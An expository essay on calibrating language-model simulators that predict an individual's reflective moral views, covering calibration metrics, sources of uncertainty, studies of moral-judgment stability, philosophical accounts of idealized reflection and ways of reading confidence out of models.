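# Can a language model know how unsure to be about a person's views on unfamiliar moral questions?

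## What it means for a prediction about a person to be calibrated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can predict how a particular person would answer a question and attach a probability to the prediction. A model used this way is a simulator, and the person whose view it predicts is the target person. The probability matters as much as the prediction, because anyone using a simulator needs to know when not to rely on it.

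Suppose a simulator is given a woman's letters and her answers to a long survey, none of which mention digital minds (computer programs that might be conscious). The simulator estimates a 60% chance that, after careful reflection, she would think digital minds deserve legal protection. What would make that 60% right?

Her own answer could not show whether the 60% was right, because 60% left open that she would be for or against protection. A probability can be checked only across many cases. If the answer was "yes" in about 60 of every 100 cases where the simulator gave 60%, the number was right in the sense that statisticians call calibration.

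Whether a simulator is calibrated depends on which cases we count. We can check its predictions against a thousand people's answers to the question about digital minds, or against this one woman's answers to a thousand questions. The first check measures its calibration for people in general, and the second measures its calibration for her. If she is unusual, the simulator can be well calibrated across people but badly calibrated across her answers.

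The 60% concerns her reflective view, which is what she would conclude after some specified process of reflection. Nobody has ever collected that conclusion from her, although a pollster could collect the answer she would give tonight.

### Why anyone wants a prediction of a reflective view

Some ethical theories give the reflective view a special standing. They hold that what a person ought to value depends on what she would want if she had the relevant facts, reasoned well and had got rid of her biases. Philosophers often call this idealized version of her an ideal adviser. If one of these theories is right, we have to know what the woman's ideal adviser would think about digital minds to know what she should think about them, and we can only find that out by prediction.

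The idea is easiest to accept in small cases. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. In a harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how he would want someone to program a very powerful AI. He could answer only after years of hypothetical education, and different courses of education would lead him to different answers. Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where the results for many people agree.

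Yudkowsky also built uncertainty into the proposal. When a person's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer rather than guess. The scheme therefore depends heavily on accurate estimates of uncertainty. If the AI were overconfident in predicting what people would want, it would act in the cases where he wanted it to stop.

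A more modest version comes from medical ethics. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to train an AI on many people's considered judgments about kidney allocation and use it to predict how people would judge if ignorance, confusion, strong emotion and bias did not mislead them. They base this on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", and treat that observer's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong. They insist that the standards remain the person's own, since most people already agree that a judgment made in ignorance or out of favouritism is a bad one. Giubilini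 and Savulescu, in *The artificial moral advisor*, go further and describe an adviser that is as dispassionate as Firth's observer but takes into account the principles and values of the person it advises.

Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truth can still want calibration on moral questions, but if she is 60% confident in a moral claim, she needs to explain what she is unsure about. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* suggests that she can be right or wrong about her own idealized values, the ones she would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed. The essay defines these values through a procedure: she retires to a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, runs experiments in virtual reality, talks to simulated philosophers, and finally writes down what she values. Without some such procedure, her 60% isn't the probability of anything in particular.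 Even with one, her values may be under-defined, so that different runs produce different answers.

Language models added a plausible way to make the prediction. Simulators of individuals already exist. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites agents that Park and colleagues grounded in interviews with the people they imitate, and Twin-2K-500, a data set from Toubia and colleagues with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. The answers in such a data set record what people said when asked, so predicting them well shows that a simulator can predict survey answers, but not that it can predict a person's reflective views.

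### How to measure calibration

The standard definition needs only one example: when a model assigns a probability of 80%, it should be correct 80% of the time. To turn this into a measurement, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into bins by their probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). In each bin, compare the average probability with the fraction of cases that came true. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight according to the number of predictions in it:

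ECE = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ |fₖ − pₖ|

Here N is the number of predictions, nₖ the number in bin k, pₖ their average probability and fₖ the fraction that came true. An ECE of zero means pₖ equals fₖ in every bin. ECE does not show the direction of each gap, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

They applied both measures to eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier: DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes. The questions ranged from science trivia to logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test. On average, the models gave their preferred answer a probability of 88% but were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points. The questions all had answers that someone could look up, and none concerned anyone's moral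 views. Newer models may also behave differently.

ECE has blind spots. Two predictions in the same bin, one too high and one too low, can cancel out, and the result shifts with the choice of bins. A more serious fault is that it gives no credit for knowing anything, which is why forecasters use a second measure, the Brier score. Write yᵢ = 1 if case i comes out "yes" and 0 if it comes out "no", and let pᵢ be the probability of "yes" that the predictor gave:

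Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A predictor that is certain and right every time scores 0, one that is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one that gives 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes.

The Brier score mixes two virtues, and a standard identity takes them apart. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, state it for proper scores in general. For the Brier score, with b for the overall fraction of "yes" cases and with every prediction in a bin having the same value, it reads:

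Brier score = b(1 − b) − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (fₖ − b)² + (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (pₖ − fₖ)²

The term b(1 − b) depends only on the population. It is larger for a question that splits people evenly, which is harder to predict, than for one on which nearly everybody agrees. The last term is miscalibration again, with squared gaps in place of absolute ones. The middle term, which lowers the score, is resolution, or how far the predictor's probabilities separate the cases that turn out differently. Resolution is high if people who get a high probability say "yes" far more often than people who get a low one, and zero if both groups say "yes" equally often.

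### Knowing the population without knowing the person

Take 1,000 people, of whom 600 would hold after reflection that digital minds deserve legal protection. Three predictors try to guess who is who.

The base-rate predictor gives everyone a probability of 0.6 without using the letters. Exactly 60% of them say "yes", so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

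The two-group predictor uses the letters to split the people into two groups of 500. It gives 0.9 to everyone in the first group, where 450 say "yes", and 0.3 to everyone in the second, where 150 say "yes". It is also perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.15, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first group and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second.

The overconfident predictor finds the same two halves but exaggerates, with 0.95 for one and 0.1 for the other.

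| Predictor | Probabilities | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.6 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Two-group | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 or 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.09 | 0.171 |

Calibration alone does not show that a predictor has information about the person. The base-rate predictor ties for the best ECE even though it uses no information about individuals. The overconfident predictor has the worst ECE, but it beats the base-rate predictor on the Brier score because its predictions reflect a good deal of information about individuals.

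The two faults also differ in how easy they are to fix. Given enough past cases, an engineer can correct the overconfident predictor by relabelling its outputs, replacing 0.95 with 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.3, which lowers the score to 0.15. Relabelling can't help the base-rate predictor, because it gives everyone 0.6 and any replacement would also be the same for everyone. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove more generally that adjusting a predictor's outputs after the fact can remove miscalibration but cannot restore information the predictor lost by reducing a person to a number.

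This hidden loss is called the grouping loss. In the example it is the difference between 0.24 and 0.15, which is also the resolution that the base-rate predictor lacks. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a cancer test. Among the patients to whom a calibrated test gives a risk of 0.6, 60% have cancer, but they may consist of one subgroup in which everybody has it and another in which only 20% do. The 60% figure is correct for the whole group but may badly mislead an individual patient. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also estimated the grouping loss of pre-trained image and language networks and found it notably in settings where the test data differed from the training data. This suggests that grouping loss may also be a problem when a model predicts people's views on unfamiliar moral questions, although the networks in the study were classifiers,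 not simulators of people.

One test by Michael and colleagues shows how well calibrated a model can be using base rates alone. Given only a person's sex and an age they have already reached, a model must guess the age at which they will die and state the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers computed the true chances from American life tables. For the five models marketed by their makers as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7), average confidence was 53.5%, the true chance of success was 54.2%, and average ECE was 0.037. The models had no other information about each person, such as whether they smoked. The test wasn't meant to measure knowledge of individuals, but a simulator could score equally well on moral questions just by knowing opinion polls equally well.

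There is direct evidence that some simulators look accurate for roughly this reason. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They converted the answers into trait scores between 1 and 5 and compared them with the people's real scores. On openness, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average, while a random draw from the general population's scores was off by 0.68. Gemma and Llama were off by only 0.47 when they were given no posts at all, so beating the random draw does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 learned something from the posts.

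The breakdown of GPT-4's openness error shows how this can happen. GPT-4 missed by about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness and by about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest, which was worse than the random draw. The median user in the sample scored 4.25, so a model that predicts fairly high openness for everyone will look good on average but be wrong about the people who differ from the rest.

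The posts helped in some cases. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, its error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 without posts to 0.68 with them. But much of that gain could have come from correcting a strange default answer, since Gemma's error on the same trait was 0.57 without posts. GPT-4's result on agreeableness was the most convincing evidence that a model had used the text. Di Cursi and colleagues measured errors in scores, not probabilities, so their results do not directly address calibration. Their models are also old or small, and a current one might well make better use of the same posts. Their control condition is still useful for studying calibration, because without it GPT-4's error of 0.50 would have looked like evidence of insight into the 125 people.

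### Ignorance and chance

Even the two-group predictor leaves a score of 0.15. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that could contribute to it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and can be removed by learning more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as with a fair coin before the toss, so further study can't remove it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to language models in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They count gaps in a model's training as epistemic and an ambiguous question as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not determine what the questioner meant.

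Both sorts of doubt can contribute to the woman's 60%. If a second box of letters would move the figure to 85%, part of the doubt was ignorance about her. But her conclusion might depend on which of two books she happened to read first, and then no number of letters would move the figure to 0 or 100%. We can't tell which is the case from the 60% alone. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a calibrated 50% for heads may describe a fair coin or two oppositely biased coins that the predictor cannot tell apart.

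Yudkowsky's proposal did not separate the sources of uncertainty. He uses "spread" to mean unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wishes, and his example is someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The 30% may come from physical randomness, from facts that are fixed but unknown, or from a calculation too long to carry out, and he counts all three as spread. Grouping them is defensible for an AI that has to decide whether to hold back, but someone deciding whether to look for more letters needs to know which source is responsible.

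The Brier score alone does not show how much a predictor could improve. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a score of 0.15, which is also the two-group predictor's score, may belong to a predictor with the best possible probabilities or to a poor one in a world where almost everything was predictable. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that which uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the information available. An hour's interview may remove doubt that no reading of the letters could. It is harder to work out from a simulator's answers how much of its uncertainty comes from ignorance about the person and how much from disagreement among people in general, and doing so requires more than one probability per person.

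### What to ask of an honest 60%

The stated probability should first agree with the model's own predictions. A simulator can answer the question about digital minds a hundred times as the woman, and the same model can write down a probability when asked how sure it is. If ninety of the hundred answers favour legal protection and the written figure is 60%, that figure misdescribes the model's prediction, whatever the woman would actually conclude. Anyone with access to the model can run this check without knowing anything about her. Because the check doesn't use her actual views, passing it proves little about whether the model predicts them correctly.

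Calibration requires a predictor's probabilities to match the facts, which is separate from being consistent. The overconfident predictor could pass the consistency check perfectly if its 0.95 and 0.1 were exactly what its repeated answers implied. Only a comparison with what people actually concluded would show that those probabilities were too extreme.

Finally, the estimate should be specific to this woman. The base-rate predictor meets the other two demands without reading anything she wrote. A crude test is to remove her letters, as Di Cursi and colleagues did with the posts, or replace them with a stranger's, and see whether the estimate changes. One unchanged estimate proves nothing, because her letters may contain equally strong evidence in both directions and leave an informed reader at 60% too. But if the estimate stays near 60% for almost everyone, it describes the population rather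 than her. A change isn't enough either, because a simulator might respond to her age or spelling by applying a stereotype that does not fit her. The changes have to make the predictions better, which means achieving a lower Brier score than the base rate does. Computing that score for the question about digital minds would require the reflective answers.

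## What there is to be uncertain about in a person's reflective view

Even a simulator with everything the woman ever wrote might be right to stay at 60%, since her conclusion could depend on which book she reads first. Her answer tonight may also differ from her answer next Tuesday. Perhaps no fact about her or the world determines which course of reading would count as careful reflection.

When a simulator gives a 60% probability that a person would answer "yes" on reflection, its uncertainty may have four sources. The simulator may lack facts about her, her answers may vary from one occasion to the next, her answer may depend on the course her reflection takes, and there may be no fact about which course counts. The first is ignorance about the person. The second and third are within-person variation, which would remain even if the simulator knew her perfectly. If no course counts more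 than another, there may be no single reflective view to predict, and then a probability of "yes" is the wrong kind of answer.

### Facts the simulator lacks

Letters that never mention digital minds can still be evidence of what she would think about them. They might show that she stopped eating meat after reading about pigs, or that she thinks only creatures with souls have rights, and either fact should change the estimate. Learning more facts reduces this part of the uncertainty on average, but a single fact can increase it. A letter about souls might lower an estimate from 85% to 60%, which is an improvement if the 85% was based on half the evidence.

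Some of the most useful facts about her concern how she changes her mind, which an ordinary opinion poll would not record. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* distinguishes people who reflect conservatively, guarding convictions they have already formed, from people who reflect open-mindedly and try to learn as much as possible before they commit. Conservative reflectors have some idea in advance where they will end up. If the woman guards the conviction that only living things matter, a simulator can be fairly sure of "no" whatever she goes on to read. If she treats everything as open, the simulator should be less sure, even if her letters are just as detailed. A simulator should therefore sometimes be more confident about one person than another, even when their survey answers are identical.

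### The same question on another day

Researchers can measure how much a person's present answers vary by asking the same question repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, capacity for work and weight. The researchers recruited 82 people for this study and analysed the 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

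On the three pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, participants stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on these controversial pairs, and only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in all six pairs. These figures slightly overstate consistency. Someone who flipped a coin through all twenty presentations of a pair would score about 59% on average, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance.

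Accidental choices don't explain much of this. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that participants' answers were less stable when those weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores (on the controversial pairs, the gap between the scores had a correlation of 0.43 with stability). If the woman gives nearly equal weight to the considerations for and against protecting digital minds, her answer tonight may be similarly unstable.

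An earlier study of trolley-type dilemmas, which Boerstler and colleagues cite, found about as much instability. Within about a week, 8 to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, switched between approving and rejecting the sacrifice of one person to save five. Most of this switching looks more like wavering than progress through reflection. When the researchers asked a third time, people who had switched once were more likely than others to switch again, and only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

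*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026), a larger kidney study, analysed 404 people who had completed between three and five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart in time, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests that some people's views were probably drifting, rather than only wavering around a fixed view.

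In one kind of drift, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and making less effort, in which case their early answers represent them better. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case we should trust the later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well. The difference matters for predicting a reflective view, because the change is noise if participants were tired, but part of the reflection the simulator is supposed to predict if they were working out what mattered to them.

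Instability also made people harder to predict. Small neural networks trained on each participant's own choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for those whose answers and fitted models were both stable. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on pooled choices, the gap was five points. Neither resembles a current simulator, and a better one might narrow the gap but couldn't close it entirely. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time and departs from it at random, the best forecast gives that answer an 86% probability each time, so even the best simulator's average Brier score can't fall below 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.12.

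In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73%. That gap is surprisingly small, but it probably understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others. The same-person models had less data, since each was fitted to one session, while the models of different people were fitted to all of their sessions. Even an artificial chooser that always followed fixed rules agreed with itself only 89% of the time by this method.

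Questioning the woman repeatedly would separate uncertainty about her next answer from uncertainty about her usual answer, which a single 60% combines. Suppose she would say "yes" on six evenings out of ten. Then the right probability that she says "yes" tonight is 60%, but a simulator that knew her well could be almost certain that "yes" is her usual answer. A report should therefore make clear whether it predicts one answer or the usual one. Her reflective view may differ from either. Long reflection might average out her moods, or her mood on the first evening might decide which book she opens and so which view she reaches.

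### Where her reflection begins

Some accounts of a person's good try to rule out such accidents. As Norlin (1995) summarises these "full information" accounts, a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for herself once she understood, through both thought and imagination, her situation and the different lives open to her. This is appealing because, if every course of reflection ends with all the facts, the order in which she learned them shouldn't matter.

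Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, identifies the ideal behind this thought as a bird's-eye point of view, a single standpoint that the person could occupy and that would include all the points of view she would have while living each of her possible lives. Rosati argues against such accounts, and an example shows the difficulty with a single standpoint most clearly.

In one possible life the woman spends ten years with a digital companion. In another she is an engineer who builds such programs and repairs them when they fail. To be fully informed, she has to see digital minds as she would in each life, and a description isn't enough for that. But she would feel affection for them in the first life and detachment in the second. These responses are part of what each life is like, and nobody can have both at once. She could live the lives in sequence, but then she would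 be an engineer who had already lost a digital friend, which would change what that life was like. If she forgot the first life before starting the second, she would have to compare them afterwards from memories or reports, and her comparison would depend on who she was by then. Full information therefore seems to produce several standpoints, depending on how she acquired it.

The same problem arises in presenting a single fact. A table of test results and a film of a program begging its owner not to switch it off might show the same behaviour, but one would probably move her more than the other. Showing her both still leaves the question of which she should see first.

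A defender can answer that these are limits of human minds, and that a large enough mind could take in everything at once. Perhaps it could, but a mind that can consider thousands of lives at once is so unlike hers that it is unclear why its verdict should count as her reflective view. Although the dispute was originally about what is good for a person, and the question about digital minds is a moral one, the same difficulty arises because her ideal adviser would also have to become fully informed in some way.

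More modest kinds of reflection involve similar choices. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole* lists several that someone would have to make even in its comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser. Years alone might make the woman lonely, while company would bring loyalties and a wish to impress. Without rivals, she might think more carefully, or she might adopt values she could never live by outside. With the rest of the world paused, she would lack the urgency that leads some people to build their lives around a cause. The adviser would have to choose some wording, which could sway her. The adviser and the simulated philosophers in the retreat are also computer programs, which complicates the question of digital minds. After years of good conversation with them, she might find it hard to deny them legal protection.

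Experimental evidence that the path matters is thin and comes from quick judgments. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeatedly gave 179 people a modified bridge dilemma, with the number of lives at stake rising and falling. Most people answered consistently. The other 24.6% either switched at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their answer for a given number depended on whether the numbers had been rising or falling. Only hysteresis is evidence of path dependence, because someone who would sacrifice one person for fifty but not for forty-nine, whichever way the numbers are moving, has a stable view with a threshold. The share of people whose path mattered may therefore be well below a quarter.

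The way researchers ask for a judgment can also affect it. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments can fully reverse from one response task to another, and concludes that people at least sometimes construct these judgments on the spot. So even the form in which the woman writes down her final verdict might change it. Neither study gave people months to think, so we don't know whether long reflection would remove these effects or increase them.

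Specifying the procedure turns this kind of uncertainty into an ordinary probability of a definite event. Suppose the woman will read two essays, one for protection and one against, in an order decided by a coin toss, and will vote a week later. The simulator estimates an 80% chance that she votes "yes" if she reads the case for protection first and a 40% chance if she reads the case against it first. Before the toss, its estimate is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. More letters can't reveal how the coin will land, but fixing the order of the essays would change the estimate to 80% or 40% without providing any new information about her.

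### When nothing picks out the right procedure

A procedure can be well defined without being the right one. Anyone who claims that one procedure reveals what the woman really values needs a standard for choosing it, and there are three obvious places to look for one.

The standard for judging how a person reflects might be independent of her, as a clock is when we check how well someone judges the time. Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone concludes, can say that the best way to reflect is the one most likely to find those facts. But if what she ought to value depends on the outcome of her reflection, there is no such independent standard. We can still require full information and sound logic, though these don't settle the order in which she considers things, whom she reflects with, or how long she takes.

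Her present attitudes might supply the standard instead. Perhaps she trusts solitude and distrusts debate. But many people have never thought about how they would want to reflect, and it is odd to let a passing opinion about debate outrank her opinions about consciousness. Her attitudes may also conflict. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu summarises another of Rosati's arguments, which is that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although these may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. On this argument, the verdict of her fully informed self lacks authority over her. Beaulieu replies by treating her ideals as part of her motives, but this doesn't tell us how much the ideals should count when they conflict with her other motives.

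The last candidate for settling which way of reflecting counts is the woman's own idealized attitudes. We could ask which procedure she would choose after reflecting on procedures, but that reflection needs a procedure too, and she may end up endorsing whichever one she starts with. Imagine that people who spend a year with a digital companion nearly always come to believe that it deserves protection. Before spending such a year herself, the woman would say that attachment had clouded their judgment, but afterwards she would say that they had noticed something she had missed. She could make both judgments without any factual or logical mistake. If nothing settles whether her reflection should include that year, then her reflective view on protecting the companion is also unsettled.

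*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole* defends the view that people partly discover and partly create their idealized values. Ideas such as doing good impartially can be made precise in several defensible ways, and which of them appeals to someone depends partly on personal factors. The essay adds that a person has to make judgment calls to set up her reflection, such as how to arrange experiments in virtual reality. If she is qualified to make those, she may be equally qualified to form some moral convictions first, since her intuitions about basic moral questions are arguably more reliable. On this view, part of the woman's answer doesn't exist yet because she hasn't decided it. She might also still feel torn after reflecting, in which case a simulator allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" will misreport her view.

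### Fixing a procedure, or counting only agreement

One reply is to choose a procedure and stop arguing about whether it is ideal. The simulator then predicts what the woman would conclude after, say, a month with a fixed reading list and two discussion partners. This reply is the most useful for calibration, because we then know exactly what would make a prediction true. However, whoever writes the reading list may partly choose the answer. A prediction for one reasonable procedure shouldn't be treated as an unqualified prediction of what she values.

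She could choose the procedure herself, which would at least give her a reason to accept its result. In a cautious version, she takes small steps. She first gets some sleep and corrects her factual mistakes, and then, slightly improved, she chooses the next improvement. She can understand and endorse each step. But even small early steps can favour one side of her over another, and if her choice of procedure varies from day to day, the simulator has to predict that variation too.

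A third reply is to count only what all reasonable procedures agree on. Yudkowsky proposes acting where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and the same rule can apply to the many possible outcomes of one person's reflection. If the woman would favour protection whether she reflected alone or in company, and whichever essay she read first, we can say that she would favour it without deciding which procedure is the right one. The difficulty is deciding which procedures are reasonable. They will agree on nothing if we admit enough strange ones, but we may have settled the question in advance if we exclude every procedure that includes the year with the companion.

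Taking the majority verdict of the procedures would give an answer more often. On a yes-or-no question, there is always a majority if an odd number of procedures all reach a verdict. But the result depends on which procedures are included, and when they split 3–2, the person still has no settled view.

Counting only agreement among procedures suggests a better form of report than a single probability. Suppose five procedures are equally reasonable and each would end in a definite "yes" or "no". The table lists three states of knowledge a simulator might be in.

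| What the simulator knows | All five "yes" | All five "no" | They disagree | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree, but not on which answer | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Three end in "yes" and two in "no" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| They may or may not agree | 45% | 25% | 30% | 60% |

In the bottom row, if the procedures disagreed, they would split evenly on average, so the average is 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 60%.

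A simulator that reported only the average would give 60% in all three cases. In the top row, the question has an answer, and more facts about the woman could reveal it. In the middle row, the simulator already has all the relevant facts, so it should report that her reflective view has no single answer and list the answer each procedure leads to. The 60% there is a probability only if someone has specified how to choose among the five procedures, for instance by drawing lots. A probability can still express doubt about whether the procedures agree, as in the bottom row, where the probability that they disagree is 30%. More letters might lower that figure, or might raise it to 100% by showing that her view depends on the procedure.

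## How confidence is read out of a simulator and how well it tracks its errors

A language model computes a probability for each word it might write next, but it does not directly compute the probability that a particular woman would favour legal protection for digital minds. Getting that probability from the model requires a procedure called a readout. Several readouts are in common use, and they can give quite different probabilities for the same person and question.

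Suppose the engineer has fixed the order of the woman's two essays, with the case for protection first, and wants the simulator's probability that she then votes "yes".

### Four readouts of one prediction

The most direct measure of confidence uses probabilities that the model already computes. Before writing each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The engineer ends the prompt where the answer should come and looks up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose these are 0.72 and 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens such as "She" or "Probably". The engineer usually ignores the other tokens and divides by the total for the two answers, which gives 0.72/0.80, or 90% for "yes". This can overstate the confidence in "yes" if most sentences beginning with "She" would have continued "would vote against".

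The conversion from scores to probabilities also depends on a setting called the temperature, T. If "Yes" has the score a and "No" has the score b, then, counting only these two answers,

P(yes) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

At a temperature of T = 1, the odds of "yes" in the example are 9 to 1. At T = 2 they fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, and as T approaches zero the probability of "yes" approaches 100%. The model has the same information about the woman in every case. An engineer can justify a temperature only by checking which one makes the probabilities match people's known answers.

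Another readout is to have the simulator answer as the woman a hundred times and count how often it answers "yes". If it has to answer in one word at T = 1, this only estimates the token probability, with a sampling error of about three percentage points. The count becomes more interesting when the model writes out some reasoning before it answers. One run might dwell on her sympathy for animals and end in "yes", while another dwells on her belief in souls and ends in "no". If r stands for a course of reasoning, the share of "yes" answers approaches

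P(yes) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(yes | r)

Suppose the reasoning leads to a 98% probability of "yes" in 70% of runs and a 5% probability in the other 30%. About 70% of the answers will be "yes", but the token probability in any single run will be 98% or 5%, because the reasoning has already determined the answer. The token probability at the end of one long run will therefore usually be extreme, even if the next run would give the opposite answer.

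These runs are different texts that the model might write. They represent the different courses her reflection might take only if the texts vary in the way her thinking would. The count also depends on the sampling temperature, and at a temperature near zero almost every run will be the same.

The engineer can instead ask the model to write a distribution over her possible answers, such as "yes 65%, no 35%". This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities. The engineer has to word the request carefully, because the model might give the share of people like her who would vote "yes", the share of evenings on which she would, or the chance that she will on the day. These numbers can differ without any of them being wrong.

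Lastly, the engineer can ask for stated confidence, which means asking for an answer and then for a rating of that answer, such as "Yes. Confidence: 85%." This differs from a stated distribution even on a yes-or-no question, where the two look equivalent, because the model has already answered "yes" when it writes the number. If there are more than two possible answers, stated confidence also doesn't show how likely each of the others is.

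With the invented numbers above, one simulator has produced four probabilities for one woman:

| Readout | Probability of "yes" | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 90% | How likely the model is to write "Yes" immediately |
| Repeated samples, with reasoning | 70% | How often the model's runs end in "yes" |
| Stated distribution | 65% | The model's written description of her possible answers |
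| Stated confidence | 85% | The model's written rating of an answer it has just given |

We can only find out which of these readouts to trust by comparing each with people's actual answers, because none is by definition the simulator's real estimate.

### What post-training does to the numbers

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The training objective is a proper score, like the Brier score, so the model does best by matching frequencies. If 60% of the passages that begin in a certain way continue with "yes", it should give "yes" a probability of 60%. That frequency in text may have little to do with the woman, but any other probability would score worse on average.

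Post-training turns this text predictor into a helpful assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for responses that people rate highly. If raters slightly prefer "yes" to "no", the model gets the most reward by always writing "yes", so a 60% probability of "yes" can drift towards 100%. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) cites earlier evidence that token probabilities pile up on one or two answers, especially in models trained with human feedback. Repeated samples have the same fault because the model draws them from the same probabilities.

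Meister and colleagues told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip. If the coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the token for heads should have a probability of 60%, but the models' token probabilities were far from the stated bias. The same models came much closer when they wrote down the distribution or a string of 30 flips. So a badly calibrated token probability doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information.

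### Describing people and imitating them

Meister and colleagues then compared the readouts on real opinions. They asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats, Republicans, men and women had answered survey questions, including which books they would read. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between answers to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the predicted and real percentages of "yes".

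| Model | Stated distribution | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every answer the same probability would have produced an error of 0.363. All three models with available token probabilities had a higher error than this when the researchers used those probabilities, and a lower one when they asked the models for a distribution. Adjusting the temperature cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, so much of its error came from probabilities that were too extreme, which rescaling can correct. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3, whose error fell only to 0.469.

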